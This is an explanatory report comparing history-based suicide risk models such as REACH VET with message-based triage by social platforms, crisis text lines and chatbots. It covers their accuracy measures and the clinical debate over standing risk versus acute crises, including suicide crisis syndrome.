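# Sudden crises and standing risk in automated self-harm triage

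## What self-harm triage systems look at, and how a sudden crisis differs from standing risk

Self-harm triage means sorting people by how urgently they seem to need help. Hospitals, social networks, crisis lines and chatbot companies now leave part of that sorting to software, which flags a small share of people or messages that may need a response. The systems differ most in their inputs. Some compute history-based flags, mainly from a person's earlier records or conversations, and others compute message-based flags from what the person is saying now.

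The two designs are based on different ideas of risk. Standing risk, which clinicians also call chronic risk, is a person's long-lasting likelihood of self-harm, inferred from history and traits such as past attempts or diagnoses. An acute situational crisis is a steep, short-lived rise in risk set off by an outside event, called the precipitating event, such as a rejection, a job loss or a diagnosis. A system built around standing risk could plausibly miss such a crisis, and how often that happens has to be measured.

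Ines and Paul are invented examples. Ines has been treated for depression for twelve years and attempted suicide eighteen months ago. This week she went to work, saw her sister and slept reasonably well. Paul has never talked to a doctor about his mood. His partner left him this morning, and by early afternoon he is having thoughts of ending his life (suicidal ideation, which can occur with or without a plan or intent). A break-up seldom fully explains a crisis, but it is what has just changed for Paul.

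### Four kinds of system

Risk models that run on health records look furthest back in time. One of the best documented is REACH VET, used by the US Veterans Health Administration. According to *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* (Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris, 2025), it draws on two years of past suicidal behaviour, diagnoses, prescriptions and use of services. Once a month it estimates each patient's risk over the next 30 days and flags the top 0.1%, which was about 6,800 people a month in 2021. Its inputs are "structured" data, which *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients* describes as data already in tabular form, such as a list of ages or a yes-or-no entry for a diagnosis. Ines would score high in an ordinary week as well as a terrible one. Paul's record, if he has one, would be mostly empty, and the model could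 not use this morning's news until he told a clinician who entered it as a code.

Detection on social platforms starts from a post. In Facebook's *Under the hood suicide prevention tools powered by AI* (2018), which the company has since marked as possibly outdated, the inputs were the text of the post, friends' comments, the time of day, the day of the week and a few circumstantial features such as reaction counts. Text carried about 80% of the weight. Worried comments from friends were a strong signal and helped to separate real distress from exaggeration about homework. Meta's current page, *Suicide prevention*, describes a similar process in which software looks for phrases and comments of concern and orders the review queue, and staff decide whether to call emergency services. According to Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026), Instagram also alerts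 parents who use its supervision tools when a teenager makes a few searches for suicide-related terms within a short time. None of these systems would pick out Ines this week, but they could pick out Paul if he posts, and would be more likely to if his friends reply.

Crisis text lines have to decide whom to answer first. In 2020 the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline answered only about 30% of incoming chats and 56% of texts, and *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* points out that a first-come, first-served queue can leave urgent messages waiting behind less urgent ones. Crisis Text Line, a US service staffed by volunteers, began in 2013 with a list of 50 alarming words. According to its post *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, the list raised false alarms when people wrote that they were *not* suicidal, and it missed people who described danger without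 using a listed word. Crisis Text Line replaced the list with a model trained on the first few messages of texters whom counsellors had later rated as high-risk. A follow-up post, *Detecting Crisis*, notes that the model "only reads the opening messages". Paul's missing medical history would therefore not put him at a disadvantage, because his place in the queue would depend on his opening messages.

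Chatbots have several layers of safeguards. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a model trained to answer with support and point people to a crisis line (988 in the US, Samaritans in the UK), and separate classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, which block replies that break the safety rules. These layers work mainly on the conversation in progress. In August 2025 the company was still researching how to make a disclosure in one chat count in the next, and it acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes underestimated severity and that safeguards could weaken over long exchanges. Some companies have since added a way to involve another person. Engadget's *Meta will alert parents if their teens discuss self harm* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, which lets users name a friend for the company to contact if they are at risk.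 In July Meta introduced a dedicated AI system that flags teenagers' chats with its assistant; staff check every flag before the company alerts a parent, according to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026). Paul may well turn to a chatbot before he talks to anyone, because he can start with a practical question about finding a flat. Evaluators have to test whether the chatbot then detects anything more than a housing problem.

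### Risk factors and warning signs

Clinicians made a similar distinction long before the software existed. Risk factors, such as a psychiatric disorder or previous self-harm, indicate vulnerability over time. Warning signs are changes in what a person says, does or feels that may point to more immediate danger, such as talk of death, withdrawal from others or a marked change in behaviour. *Suicide Prevention in Youth* places warning signs in the 24 hours or less before a suicidal experience, and notes that most earlier research on young people identified who was at greatest risk but not when.

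*Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration* covers about 269,000 clinical evaluations and shows that standing risk factors and warning signs behave differently over time. It reports hazard ratios, which express how many times faster an outcome occurs in people with a given feature than in people without it. The ratio for a prior attempt was 1.42 for death within a year but 0.88 for death within 30 days, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. For direct preparations for suicide, a warning sign, the ratio was 4.50 within 30 days and 2.85 within a year. These results don't establish that past attempts are irrelevant in the short run. Only 144 deaths fell within 30 days, so the estimate for prior attempts is imprecise (0.51 to 1.51, a range that includes the one-year figure). About two thirds of the evaluations also recorded suicidal ideation,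 so clinicians already had reason to worry about much of this group. In such a group, a past attempt may do little to distinguish those at higher risk, even if it does a lot in the general population.

Clinicians rate the two kinds of risk separately. *Suicidal and self-harm behaviors in emergency psychiatry* defines chronic risk as a baseline of vulnerability and acute risk as a recent escalation, often in response to an identifiable stressor. By these definitions, a patient like Ines may not need a hospital bed, while someone with Paul's blank history may need urgent help. *Assessment of Rates of Suicide Risk Screening* compared veterans who had screened positive in emergency or urgent care with those who had screened positive in ordinary outpatient clinics. Clinicians judged acute risk high about four times as often in the emergency group (34.1% against 8.5%), but chronic risk high only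 about twice as often (20.7% against 9.5%).

Pisani, Murrie and Silverman (2015), in *Reformulating Suicide Risk Formulation*, offer perhaps the most useful terms for this distinction, both borrowed from research on violence. Risk status compares a person with other people and is based mostly on enduring facts. Risk state compares a person with themselves at an earlier time. The paper also asks clinicians to name foreseeable changes, the events that could quickly raise this patient's risk, so that the patient leaves with a plan for each. The scheme is meant for prevention, and the paper says that a patient's worst past point would probably be more useful than the present state for improving long-term predictions. It also says that the scheme's reliability still needs testing.

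### Two questions that look like one

It is easy to slide from "history-based flags miss people" to "history-based flags miss sudden crises". The slide runs together how fast a crisis comes on and whether the person already has a record that the system can read. Someone can have either without the other:

| | Record the system can see | No record the system can see |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis comes on quickly | Sudden, on record: months from now, Ines loses her job on a Tuesday and is in danger that night | Sudden, no record: Paul, this afternoon |
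| Crisis builds slowly | Slow, on record: a man in treatment grows more depressed over a winter, misses appointments and turns up twice in an emergency department | Slow, no record: a student withdraws over a year and tells nobody |

Ines's present week belongs in none of the four cells because she has standing risk but no crisis. If her Tuesday crisis happens, a health-record model may well have flagged her already, but the flag will contain no information about that day. The same model misses both Paul and the student, and suddenness is not why it misses the student. So a large number of missed people isn't by itself evidence that outside events cause history-based flags to fail. Showing that would require a comparison down a column, between sudden and slow crises in people with similar records.

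Both axes are less clear-cut than they look in the table. Which column a person falls in depends on the system. A text line has no access to Ines's thick hospital file, and her hospital would have no record of a year of candid chatbot conversations. Contact with doctors doesn't guarantee a useful record either. *Implementing Machine Learning Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Clinical Practice* cites estimates that as many as three in four people who die by suicide saw a health care provider in the preceding year, yet most of those visits have no documented mental health diagnosis.

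A crisis may have begun before the day a system first notices it. Pisani and colleagues describe a man who arrives in a psychiatric emergency department after a routine questionnaire at his doctor's office. His case could pass for a new emergency, but his risk had risen six months earlier, during a crisis in his marriage, and had stayed about level since. The only new thing that day was the questionnaire. A chatbot without memory of earlier chats would mistake long-standing despair for a new crisis when someone first mentions it.

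### Measuring how often the flags are right

Three measures recur in this field. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are true cases. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*, supply real counts to work them out on. They computed the model's scores for five months of 2018 and checked who attempted or died by suicide in the following 30 days. An average month looked like this, with the remaining cells filled in by subtraction:

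| | Attempted or died by suicide | Did neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 325 | 5,951 | 6,276 |
| Not flagged | 1,911 | 6,268,922 | 6,270,833 |
| Total | 2,236 | 6,274,873 | 6,277,109 |

Sensitivity is 14.5% (325 of 2,236), specificity is 99.9% (6,268,922 of 6,274,873), and positive predictive value is 5.2% (325 of 6,276). Flagged patients had the outcome about 170 times as often as everyone else, but about 19 in 20 flagged patients did not have it. This is because the base rate, meaning how common the outcome is in the population being checked, is only about 36 in 100,000 per month, so even a tiny error rate among millions of non-cases produces more false flags than true ones.

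Accuracy, the share of people a system classifies correctly, is close to useless here because a program that flagged nobody would be right about 99.96% of these patients. The 90.2% accuracy that Crisis Text Line reported for its 2017 model is hard to interpret for the same reason. Its other results are more informative. On more than 45,000 new conversations, the model had 52% fewer false alarms and 13% fewer misses than the old word list.

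Harris and colleagues caution that the prevention programme was running at the time and may have averted some attempts among the people flagged. They think the effect was small, because an earlier evaluation found only a 5% drop in documented attempts and no effect on deaths.

### What counts as a hit

Crisis Text Line reports that its later model identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk. This isn't comparable with the veterans' 14.5%, so the sixfold difference doesn't show that reading messages works better than reading records. Everyone in the text line's data had contacted a crisis service. A hit there meant agreement with a counsellor's rating after the same conversation, whereas a hit for REACH VET meant an attempt or a death during the following month.

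A model's measured accuracy depends on the outcome it is scored against, even when the people and flags stay the same. When Harris and colleagues scored the same 6,276 monthly flags on death alone, an average of 3.4 of the month's 179 deaths fell in the flagged group. Sensitivity dropped from 14.5% to about 2%, and positive predictive value from 5.2% to 0.054%. Part of the fall in positive predictive value was unavoidable, because even a perfect model could not have exceeded 3% with 6,276 flags and 179 deaths. Deaths were also much rarer than attempts in *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, where a suicide attempt followed 0.65% of mental health specialty visits within 90 days and a death by suicide followed 0.023%.

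Suicidal ideation and suicide attempts differ in their risk factors as well as in how common they are. *Evidence for the biopsychosocial model of suicide* (2024) reports that depressive disorders are associated with ideation without a plan or attempt, while personality, alcohol use and anxiety disorders raise the risk of an attempt. Twin studies put heritability, the share of the variation between people explained by genetic differences, at 47% for ideation, 30% for attempts and 17% for deaths. A model that is good at finding people who think about suicide may therefore find a partly different group from those who go on to attempt it.

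There are still decent reasons to pick the more common target. Meerwijk and colleagues retrained REACH VET on attempts and deaths combined. They argued that the model learns more from more events and that preventing attempts is worthwhile in itself. In the group they studied, veterans involved with the criminal courts, the retrained model's positive predictive value reached 12.4%. But fewer than ten of the flagged patients died by suicide in any month, and we can infer little about deaths from the gain on the combined target.

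Systems that read messages mostly learn from people's judgements of the text. Facebook trained its classifier on posts that friends had reported and its reviewers' decisions about them. For the text line, the standard is a counsellor's assessment. *Text Psychometrics*, a study of the line's conversations, describes this assessment as a fixed sequence of questions about thoughts, plans, access to means and a 48-hour timeframe. A model can match such judgements closely and also miss the same things, including any crisis that the person never put into words.

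Chatbot evaluations often assess the chatbot's responses rather than the person's risk. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies than its earlier model GPT-4o. That figure measures how the chatbot responds once an emergency is evident. A chatbot could respond safely to every stated intention and still take Paul's question about flats at face value.

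## The case for flagging people from their history

Many clinics ask patients whether they are thinking about suicide, but many of the people who go on to attempt it say no. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (Simon, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) reports that a third of attempts and deaths among outpatients occurred in people who had answered "not at all" to a routine question about thoughts of death or self-harm. In the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), according to McCarthy's *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, 72% of suicides were among patients who had screened negative on the same question. Some of these people may have hidden their thoughts, while others may have answered truthfully, weeks before a crisis began.

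Health-record models use the past attempts, diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital stays already on file for millions of people, so they can score all of those people without anyone having to confide in a clinician that day. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, ran such a model live on 77,973 patients with no extra data collection and no face-to-face screening. The model performed well outside psychiatry, though not equally well in every setting. *Validation of an Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Modeling Approach* covers more than 3.7 million patients in five US health systems.

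The builders also think ordinary clinical detection is weaker than people assume. Half of those who die by suicide make a health care visit in their last month, according to *Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment* (2022), so there is an opportunity to help. But Simon and colleagues describe ordinary detection as hardly better than chance. They present the model as building on clinicians' work. Its inputs are mostly clinicians' diagnoses and prescriptions, and it is meant to "consistently combine millions of providers' individual judgements". *Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that among children in emergency departments, a record-based algorithm uniquely identified 127% more patients with later attempts than in-person screening did. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Using Electronic Health Records*, from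 the US National Institute of Mental Health, Gregory Simon said the tools are "now accurate enough to help clinicians identify people at high risk".

### How to build a health-record model

The 2018 model is a good one to examine in detail because Simon and colleagues published their code and every coefficient. They worked with seven US health systems that together insure about eight million people.

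They scored each visit separately, so a person's score can rise or fall from one appointment to the next. They included every visit to a mental health clinic between 2009 and mid-2015, and every primary care visit at which a clinician recorded a mental health diagnosis, for patients aged 13 or older. The data covered about 20 million visits by 3 million people.

For each visit, the researchers searched up to five years of records and turned what they found into yes-or-no indicators. Most diagnoses had three overlapping indicators, covering the past 90 days, the past year and the past five years. Ines, from the earlier example, attempted suicide eighteen months ago, so she would have a "yes" for an attempt in the past five years and a "no" for the past year and the past 90 days. Other indicators covered psychiatric prescriptions, inpatient and emergency care, general medical conditions, age,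 sex, race, insurance, neighbourhood income and any answers to the depression questionnaire. There were 149 indicators, plus 164 combinations of them, such as a past attempt together with the patient's age.

The researchers labeled each visit by whether the patient attempted suicide or died by suicide in the following 90 days. They identified attempts from injury codes in medical records and insurance claims, and deaths from state death records. They included injuries of undetermined intent, which raised the count of probable attempts by about a quarter.

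Then they trained the model on a random 65% of the visits. The method, logistic regression, gives each indicator a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and each b is a weight learned in training. With 313 candidate predictors, some would look useful by chance. The researchers therefore used a variant called LASSO, which penalises the total size of the weights so that weak predictors shrink to zero and drop out. LASSO also makes the remaining weights somewhat too small, so the researchers estimated them again in a second step that accounted for some patients having several visits. For attempts after a mental health visit, 94 predictors remained, compared with only 29 for deaths after a primary care visit, probably because there were so few deaths to learn from.

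Finally they scored the 35% of visits that the model had not seen and ranked them. For mental health visits the result looked like this, with one model ranking visits by risk of an attempt and another by risk of death:

| Score band | Actual risk of an attempt within 90 days | Share of attempts | Share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | 12.7% | 10% | 12% |
| Next 0.5% | 8.1% | 6% | 11% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | 4.2% | 27% | 25% |
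| 90th to 95th | 1.8% | 15% | 16% |
| 75th to 90th | 0.9% | 21% | 16% |
| 50th to 75th | 0.3% | 13% | 13% |
| Bottom half | 0.1% | 8% | 6% |

The 5% of mental health visits with the highest predicted risk accounted for 43% of the attempts and 48% of the deaths. For primary care, the figures were 48% and 43%. The model predicted a risk of 13.0% for the top band, which was close to the actual rate. The four models had an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.83 and 0.86. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so random guessing would get 0.5.

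Where to draw the line in the ranking depends on what the health system has the resources to do and how many false flags it will tolerate. Simon and colleagues suggest a structured risk assessment when predicted risk of an attempt passes 5%, which is roughly the top 5% of mental health visits, and a personal safety plan when it passes 10%, roughly the top 1%. About 19 in 20 people above the 5% threshold will not attempt suicide in the next 90 days. The researchers argue that doctors accept similar odds from the scores they use for stroke and heart disease, and that those scores often count events over many years.

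The 43% figure is a share of the visits that preceded an attempt, not of the attempts themselves. The study found 24,133 attempts but about 88,800 visits with an attempt in the following 90 days, so the average attempt is counted nearly four times. People who see clinicians often count for more and also have the fullest records, so the top 5% would probably catch less than 43% of separate attempts. The study also split the data randomly by visit, so one patient's visits could land in both the training and the test data, and the test is a better measure of performance on new visits than on new people.

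A health system also doesn't learn of an attempt if the person never seeks care, so the outcome data omit it. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that if these attempts are concentrated among low-scoring patients, the model will look better than it is. Someone with a thin record who survives an attempt during a sudden crisis and tells nobody would not be counted as a miss.

### REACH VET

The VHA's model, REACH VET, applies the same idea to a whole health system. It treats each patient in each month as a separate observation. According to McCarthy, the VHA built the model with data from 2009 to 2011, using every patient who died by suicide, in the month of the death, and a 1% sample of patients who survived a given month. A logistic regression on 381 variables then ranked patients, and those in the top 0.1% died by suicide at about 30 times the overall rate. In 2017, the epidemiologist Ronald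 Kessler and colleagues used machine learning to cut the list to 61 variables, which made monthly scoring practical and reduced the overlap between related measures. The VHA began the national roll-out early that year.

McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* that the software scores everyone who has had inpatient or outpatient care from the VHA in the past two years. It flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores at each of 141 facilities, so whether a patient is flagged depends partly on who else uses the same facility. A coordinator tells the flagged patient's clinician, who reviews the care plan and contacts the patient.

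Harris and colleagues list the kinds of variable in the original 381:

- age, marital status, race and ethnicity, and homelessness
- past suicide attempts
- mental health diagnoses such as depression and substance use disorder
- medical diagnoses, including pain
- use of care, such as emergency visits and discharge from a psychiatric ward
- medication

The model's inputs for homelessness and marital status are close to records of life events, but they don't include the date someone lost a home or a marriage. Harris and colleagues point out that the model has no input for involvement with the criminal courts, even though veterans with such involvement have one of the highest suicide rates among VHA patients.

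The accuracy figures in the previous section describe this first version, which the VHA replaced with REACH VET 2.0 in June 2025. According to *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, from the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), the developers used records of more than 7 million veterans from 2016 to 2019 and 650 predictors that change over time, including some about the area where a person lives. ORNL reports that the new model identifies more cases and concentrates risk more tightly. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) adds that the model includes military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence and no longer uses race or ethnicity. Both additions weaken the claim that using a patient's history requires no disclosure, because a clinician usually knows about either one only if the patient mentioned it,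 that day or years before.

### Emergency departments

The most recent large test comes from emergency care. *Comparing Risk Prediction for Suicide Attempts and Deaths After Emergency Department Visits* (*Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*, March 2026) covers 872,627 emergency department visits made between 2015 and 2022 by 511,559 US patients with a mental health disorder. The researchers found 4,525 nonfatal suicide attempts and 434 suicide deaths within 180 days of a visit. They trained models with 143 features on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest.

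The AUC was 0.874 for nonfatal attempts and 0.787 for deaths. The researchers also took the model that had learned from nonfatal attempts and checked how well it found each outcome, using the cut-off at which sensitivity and specificity add up to the most:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Nonfatal attempts | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Deaths | 78.1% | 67.3% |

These sensitivities are far higher than REACH VET's, but the cut-offs are also far looser. The lower row's cut-off would flag about 286,000 of the 872,627 visits and catch around 340 deaths, or one for every 840 flags. The upper row's would catch one attempt for every 45 flags. No emergency department could offer intensive follow-up to a third of its psychiatric patients, so the table is better read as a measure of how well the model ranks people than as a plan for follow-up.

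The strongest predictor of nonfatal attempts was suicidal ideation at the emergency visit itself, followed by being over 65, which was associated with lower risk, and a suicide-related event in the previous 180 days. For deaths, the strongest predictors were male sex, depressive disorders and white race. Eleven of the top fifteen predictors were the same for both outcomes.

A good part of this "history" model's predictive power comes from what the patient told a doctor that day. Age, sex and other demographics alone gave an AUC of 0.705 for nonfatal attempts. Adding the mental health information from the visit raised it to 0.838, and adding everything else, including the previous six months of records, raised it only to 0.874. The older records may be more useful than that last increase suggests, because the information added first had already captured some of the same risk. Still, anyone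 who cites the study in favour of history-based flags should say that the patients had just come to an emergency department.

### Sudden crises in people with a record

The best reply to the objection that history-based flags miss sudden crises is that the flags only need to identify the people whom a bad event would put in most danger, without predicting the event itself. Simon and colleagues say suicidal behaviour probably occurs when clinical risk factors, bad life events and access to means come together. If that is right, a job loss or a break-up will lead to a crisis more often in someone who is already vulnerable, and that vulnerability may be on record years beforehand.

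Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 people go through a break-up in the same month. Of these, 1,000 have a past attempt or a serious diagnosis on record, and 2% of them attempt suicide in the aftermath, compared with 0.2% of the other 9,000. That makes 20 people in the first group and 18 in the second. A model that flagged the 1,000 from their history, with no data on break-ups, would have flagged more than half of the people who went into crisis, even though every crisis was sudden.

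The scenario is plausible, since Simon and colleagues cite research showing that half of people who die by suicide, and two thirds of those who survive an attempt, had some mental health diagnosis or treatment in the previous year. Ines had one or the other too. If she loses her job some months from now, her clinician may already have written a safety plan with her because of an earlier flag.

The strength of the argument depends on the cut-off. In the invented case the flag covered 10% of people, and in Simon and colleagues' data the top 10% of mental health visits did account for 58% of attempts. REACH VET flags only 0.1%, so the great majority of veterans who die by suicide are outside the flagged group, and very few sudden crises could be inside it, however vulnerable the people are. The argument also assumes that sudden crises are about as common among people with records as slow ones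 are. The 2018 study can't test this because its data contained no life events, and its 43% figure includes both attempts that followed a shock and attempts that followed a long decline.

### What the builders concede

Simon and colleagues acknowledge that health records do not reflect "job loss, bereavement, or relationship disruption", and they expect that data on these events would certainly make prediction more accurate.

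They concede less about timing, with some reason. A score from the 2018 model covers the next 90 days as a whole, so a 5.4% chance of an attempt doesn't show which week is the dangerous one. When the researchers shortened the window to 30 days, they got similar accuracy from similar predictors. Kessler's group found much the same in *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*, which covers 391,018 VHA admissions. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.82 whether the horizon was one week or six months. This can be read in the model's favour, since it ranks people about as well for the coming week as for the coming half-year. It also suggests that the models mostly measure something that changes slowly.

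The developers of these systems argue that a slow-moving score is good enough for their purpose. The help that a health system can offer a high-risk patient, such as more frequent appointments or a call after a missed one, takes weeks or months to deliver, so knowing who is at risk matters more than knowing on which day they are at risk. The scores also change over time. Between March 2017 and December 2018, 40,816 people entered REACH VET's top tier for the first time. That is about 1,850 a month, more than a quarter of the roughly 6,500 people on the list in any month. But a score can change only after the patient's record changes and the next monthly run is complete.

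A second concession is that the flagged group leaves out many patients who die by suicide. McCarthy notes that patients at more moderate risk account for a substantial part of all suicides. According to *Characterizing veteran suicide decedents that were not classified as high suicide risk*, REACH VET does not accurately classify the risk of most patients who die by suicide. A health system can lower the cut-off to reach more of them, but each reduction also flags many more people who are in no danger.

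The last limit, which no cut-off can fix, is that the models don't score everyone. The 2018 model scores only people who have just had a visit with a mental health component, and REACH VET only people who have used VHA care in the past two years. Simon and colleagues estimate that a third to a half of those who attempt or die by suicide have no recent mental health treatment or recorded diagnosis. If their top 5% of visits captures 43% to 48% of attempts among the rest, the flag would reach roughly a fifth to a third of all attempts. Neither model would give Paul, whose partner left him this morning, a score.

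## The case that a crisis is a passing state set off by events

Many clinicians and researchers think of a suicidal crisis as an episode that begins, peaks and ends, on top of a person's usual risk. They would want to know that Paul's partner left him this morning and whether he can see any way out. The idea dates back at least to 1958, when the psychiatrist Erwin Ringel described a "presuicidal syndrome" of mental constriction, inhibited aggression turned on the self, and suicidal ideation, according to *Symptoms of the suicide crisis syndrome and associated risk factors*.

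### Vulnerability and the events that act on it

The oldest account still in common use is the stress-diathesis model (a diathesis is a predisposition). The psychiatrist John Mann and colleagues published a well-known version in 1999, after comparing psychiatric inpatients who had attempted suicide with inpatients who never had. Clinicians' ratings of the severity of the current illness did not differ between the groups, but the patients who had attempted suicide felt more depressed, gave fewer reasons for living, and had been more aggressive and impulsive over their lives. Mann proposed that stress leads to a suicidal act mainly in people already predisposed to one. The stress in his model is often the psychiatric illness itself, so it need not come from outside the person.

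Psychologist David Rudd's fluid vulnerability theory, published in 2006, describes how suicide risk changes over time. According to the theory, everyone has a baseline level of risk, which is fairly stable and differs from person to person. An event can push someone above their baseline into an acute episode, but the episode is temporary, and risk falls back once the aggravating factors ease. People who have attempted suicide several times have a higher baseline, enter acute episodes more easily, and recover more slowly.

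One simple way to write this down is:

change in risk per hour = −a × (current risk − baseline) + shocks

The shocks are events, and *a* is the speed of recovery. After a single shock, the excess over baseline halves every 0.69/*a* hours. A person's history helps estimate the baseline and perhaps *a*, but it is almost no help in predicting when the next shock will arrive.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that risk runs from 0 to 10 and becomes dangerous at 8. Ines, who has a past attempt, has a baseline of 3, and Paul's is 0. A five-point shock would put Ines in danger and leave Paul at 5, so someone who had read both histories would be right to worry more about Ines. But this morning Paul had an eight-point shock and Ines had none, so he is now in danger and she is still at 3.

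Hardly anyone who holds this view denies standing risk. Its supporters could accept that a history-based flag finds the people whom a bad event would endanger most, but they deny that it can show when the danger will come. Galynker, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Suicide Crisis Syndrome*, grant that a past attempt reflects a long-term increase in risk. They object that clinicians can't use it to monitor someone's present state or to identify anyone who is about to make a first attempt.

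### The suicide crisis syndrome

Igor Galynker, a psychiatrist at Mount Sinai in New York, has spent more than fifteen years trying to describe the acute state precisely enough for clinicians to recognise it. His Narrative Crisis Model places it last in a sequence of four stages. Mount Sinai describes the first stage as long-term vulnerability, such as childhood trauma, perfectionism or substance abuse. The second is stressful events, which may lead to the third, a "suicidal narrative" in which people see themselves as a burden, alone and without a future. If that narrative becomes intense enough, it can bring on the acute state, which Galynker calls suicide crisis syndrome.

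In an interview for Psychiatric Times' *Suicide Risk Assessment in Patients Denying Suicidal Intent* (2026), Galynker said that the syndrome lasts "about a week at most" and the narrative stage before it about three months. So an acute crisis can have warning signs, and he thinks there is usually time to notice the narrative forming.

For a diagnosis, Galynker and colleagues require frantic hopelessness or entrapment, meaning an overwhelming urge to escape a situation that feels both unbearable and inescapable. The patient must also have at least one symptom from each of four groups:

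- disturbed emotion: emotional pain, rapid mood swings, extreme anxiety, or a new inability to feel interest or pleasure
- loss of control over thinking: constant rumination, rigid negative thoughts, a flood of thoughts, or repeated unsuccessful efforts to push them away
- overarousal: agitation, hypervigilance, irritability or insomnia
- acute social withdrawal: seeing people less, or becoming evasive with those close to them

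They exclude delirium and confusion, and the states of mind that precede political protest suicides and physician-assisted deaths.

The list deliberately omits suicidal ideation. Galynker and colleagues say that up to 75% of people who die by suicide explicitly denied intent at their last meeting with a health professional. Other estimates are lower. Undark's *Can a New Diagnosis Help Prevent Suicide?* cites a 2019 meta-analysis of 71 studies, in which about 60% had denied suicidal thoughts to a psychiatrist or general practitioner. Becker's Behavioral Health's *What to know about suicide crisis syndrome* cites a review in which about half had denied ideation in their last week or month.

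According to Undark, Gregory Simon, who led the 2018 outpatient study, and his colleagues interviewed 26 people who had attempted suicide after denying suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire. Some had lied, some had given the answer they hoped would become true, and others had not been having suicidal thoughts. A better-worded question might help with the first two groups, but not with the third. Galynker and colleagues add that asking about suicidal thoughts leaves patients to diagnose their own risk at one of the worst moments of their lives.

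Other researchers who see crises as short-lived states do rely on patients disclosing suicidal thoughts. Thomas Joiner, a psychologist at Florida State University, has proposed a rival diagnosis, acute suicidal affective disturbance, defined mainly by a steep rise in suicidal intent over hours or days. If someone like Paul admitted his thoughts, he might meet Joiner's criteria the same day but might not meet Galynker's, depending on whether he had also started to withdraw and lose sleep.

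### Evidence that the syndrome is a state

Galynker and colleagues report that psychiatric inpatients' median score on their questionnaire was more than 60% lower at discharge than at admission. The drop fits a passing state, although people tend to enter hospital at their worst and would probably score lower on most measures of distress a week or two later. Scores at admission and discharge correlated at 0.53, so patients who arrived with the highest scores tended to leave with relatively high ones, and some of what the questionnaire measures seems to be lasting.

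The syndrome appears to be distinct from existing psychiatric diagnoses. In a study of 1,064 psychiatric patients with past suicidal thoughts or attempts, it had no significant association with major depression, bipolar disorder, generalised anxiety, schizophrenia or post-traumatic stress disorder. It was significantly associated with past attempts in some samples of patients but not in others. Galynker and colleagues argue that we should expect only a modest link if the state is brief. This evidence suggests that a model based on health records would be poor at identifying who has the syndrome today.

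The evidence on prediction is fairly encouraging. In most of the samples that Galynker and colleagues review, the syndrome predicted suicide attempts over the following month or two, even after researchers adjusted for past attempts, mental illness and ideation. One small inpatient sample was an exception. The evidence that events set off the syndrome is thinner. In a survey of 5,528 people in ten countries during the COVID-19 pandemic, the number of stressful life events was associated two to three times more strongly with the syndrome than with ideation. But the survey measured events and the syndrome at the same time, and people in a desperate state may remember more events or count more of them as stressful.

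### Whether it should be a diagnosis

Galynker's group wants the syndrome added to the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's handbook of diagnoses. The manual has a code for past suicidal behaviour but none for the acute state, and the group believes an official diagnosis would change medical training, insurance cover and research on treatment. The 2025 article sets out the evidence for inclusion. According to Mount Sinai, the group had already applied and the manual's committee had asked for more data. The group planned to supply it in a new application in 2026. If the steering committee finds the evidence sufficient, the American Psychiatric Association posts a proposal for public comment before its board of trustees decides.

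Some critics worry about what an official label would do to a person's insurance, job and standing. Others think psychiatry would be treating normal reactions to a crisis as illness. The criteria make that a reasonable fear, since someone whose partner has just left may well be in emotional pain, ruminating, sleepless and avoiding friends. Only the entrapment criterion does much to distinguish a dangerous state from ordinary heartbreak. Galynker and colleagues leave these questions out as beyond the scope of a research review.

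Some experts also have doubts about the evidence. The historian and psychiatrist George Makari told Undark that "far too many diagnoses in psychiatry come and go". Michael First, who oversaw earlier revisions of the DSM, found the idea appealing but wanted proof that it was accurate. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Revised Suicide Crisis Inventory (SCI‐2) in Germany*, which tests a German version of the questionnaire, borrows the phrase "illusion of short-term prediction" for what it considers a critical limitation of such syndromes.

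Some of the group's own figures support the doubters. In the pandemic survey, 14.1% of American participants scored above the cut-off for a current syndrome. If 14% of people are in that state at any moment and it lasts a week at most, the average person has about seven episodes a year. That is hard to believe of the final stage before suicidal behaviour. Either the state lasts much longer than a week or, as seems more likely, especially in a pandemic, the questionnaire's cut-off includes many people who are very distressed but not in that state. Clinicians can also use a checklist, which may be stricter, but researchers were still validating the full version in 2025.

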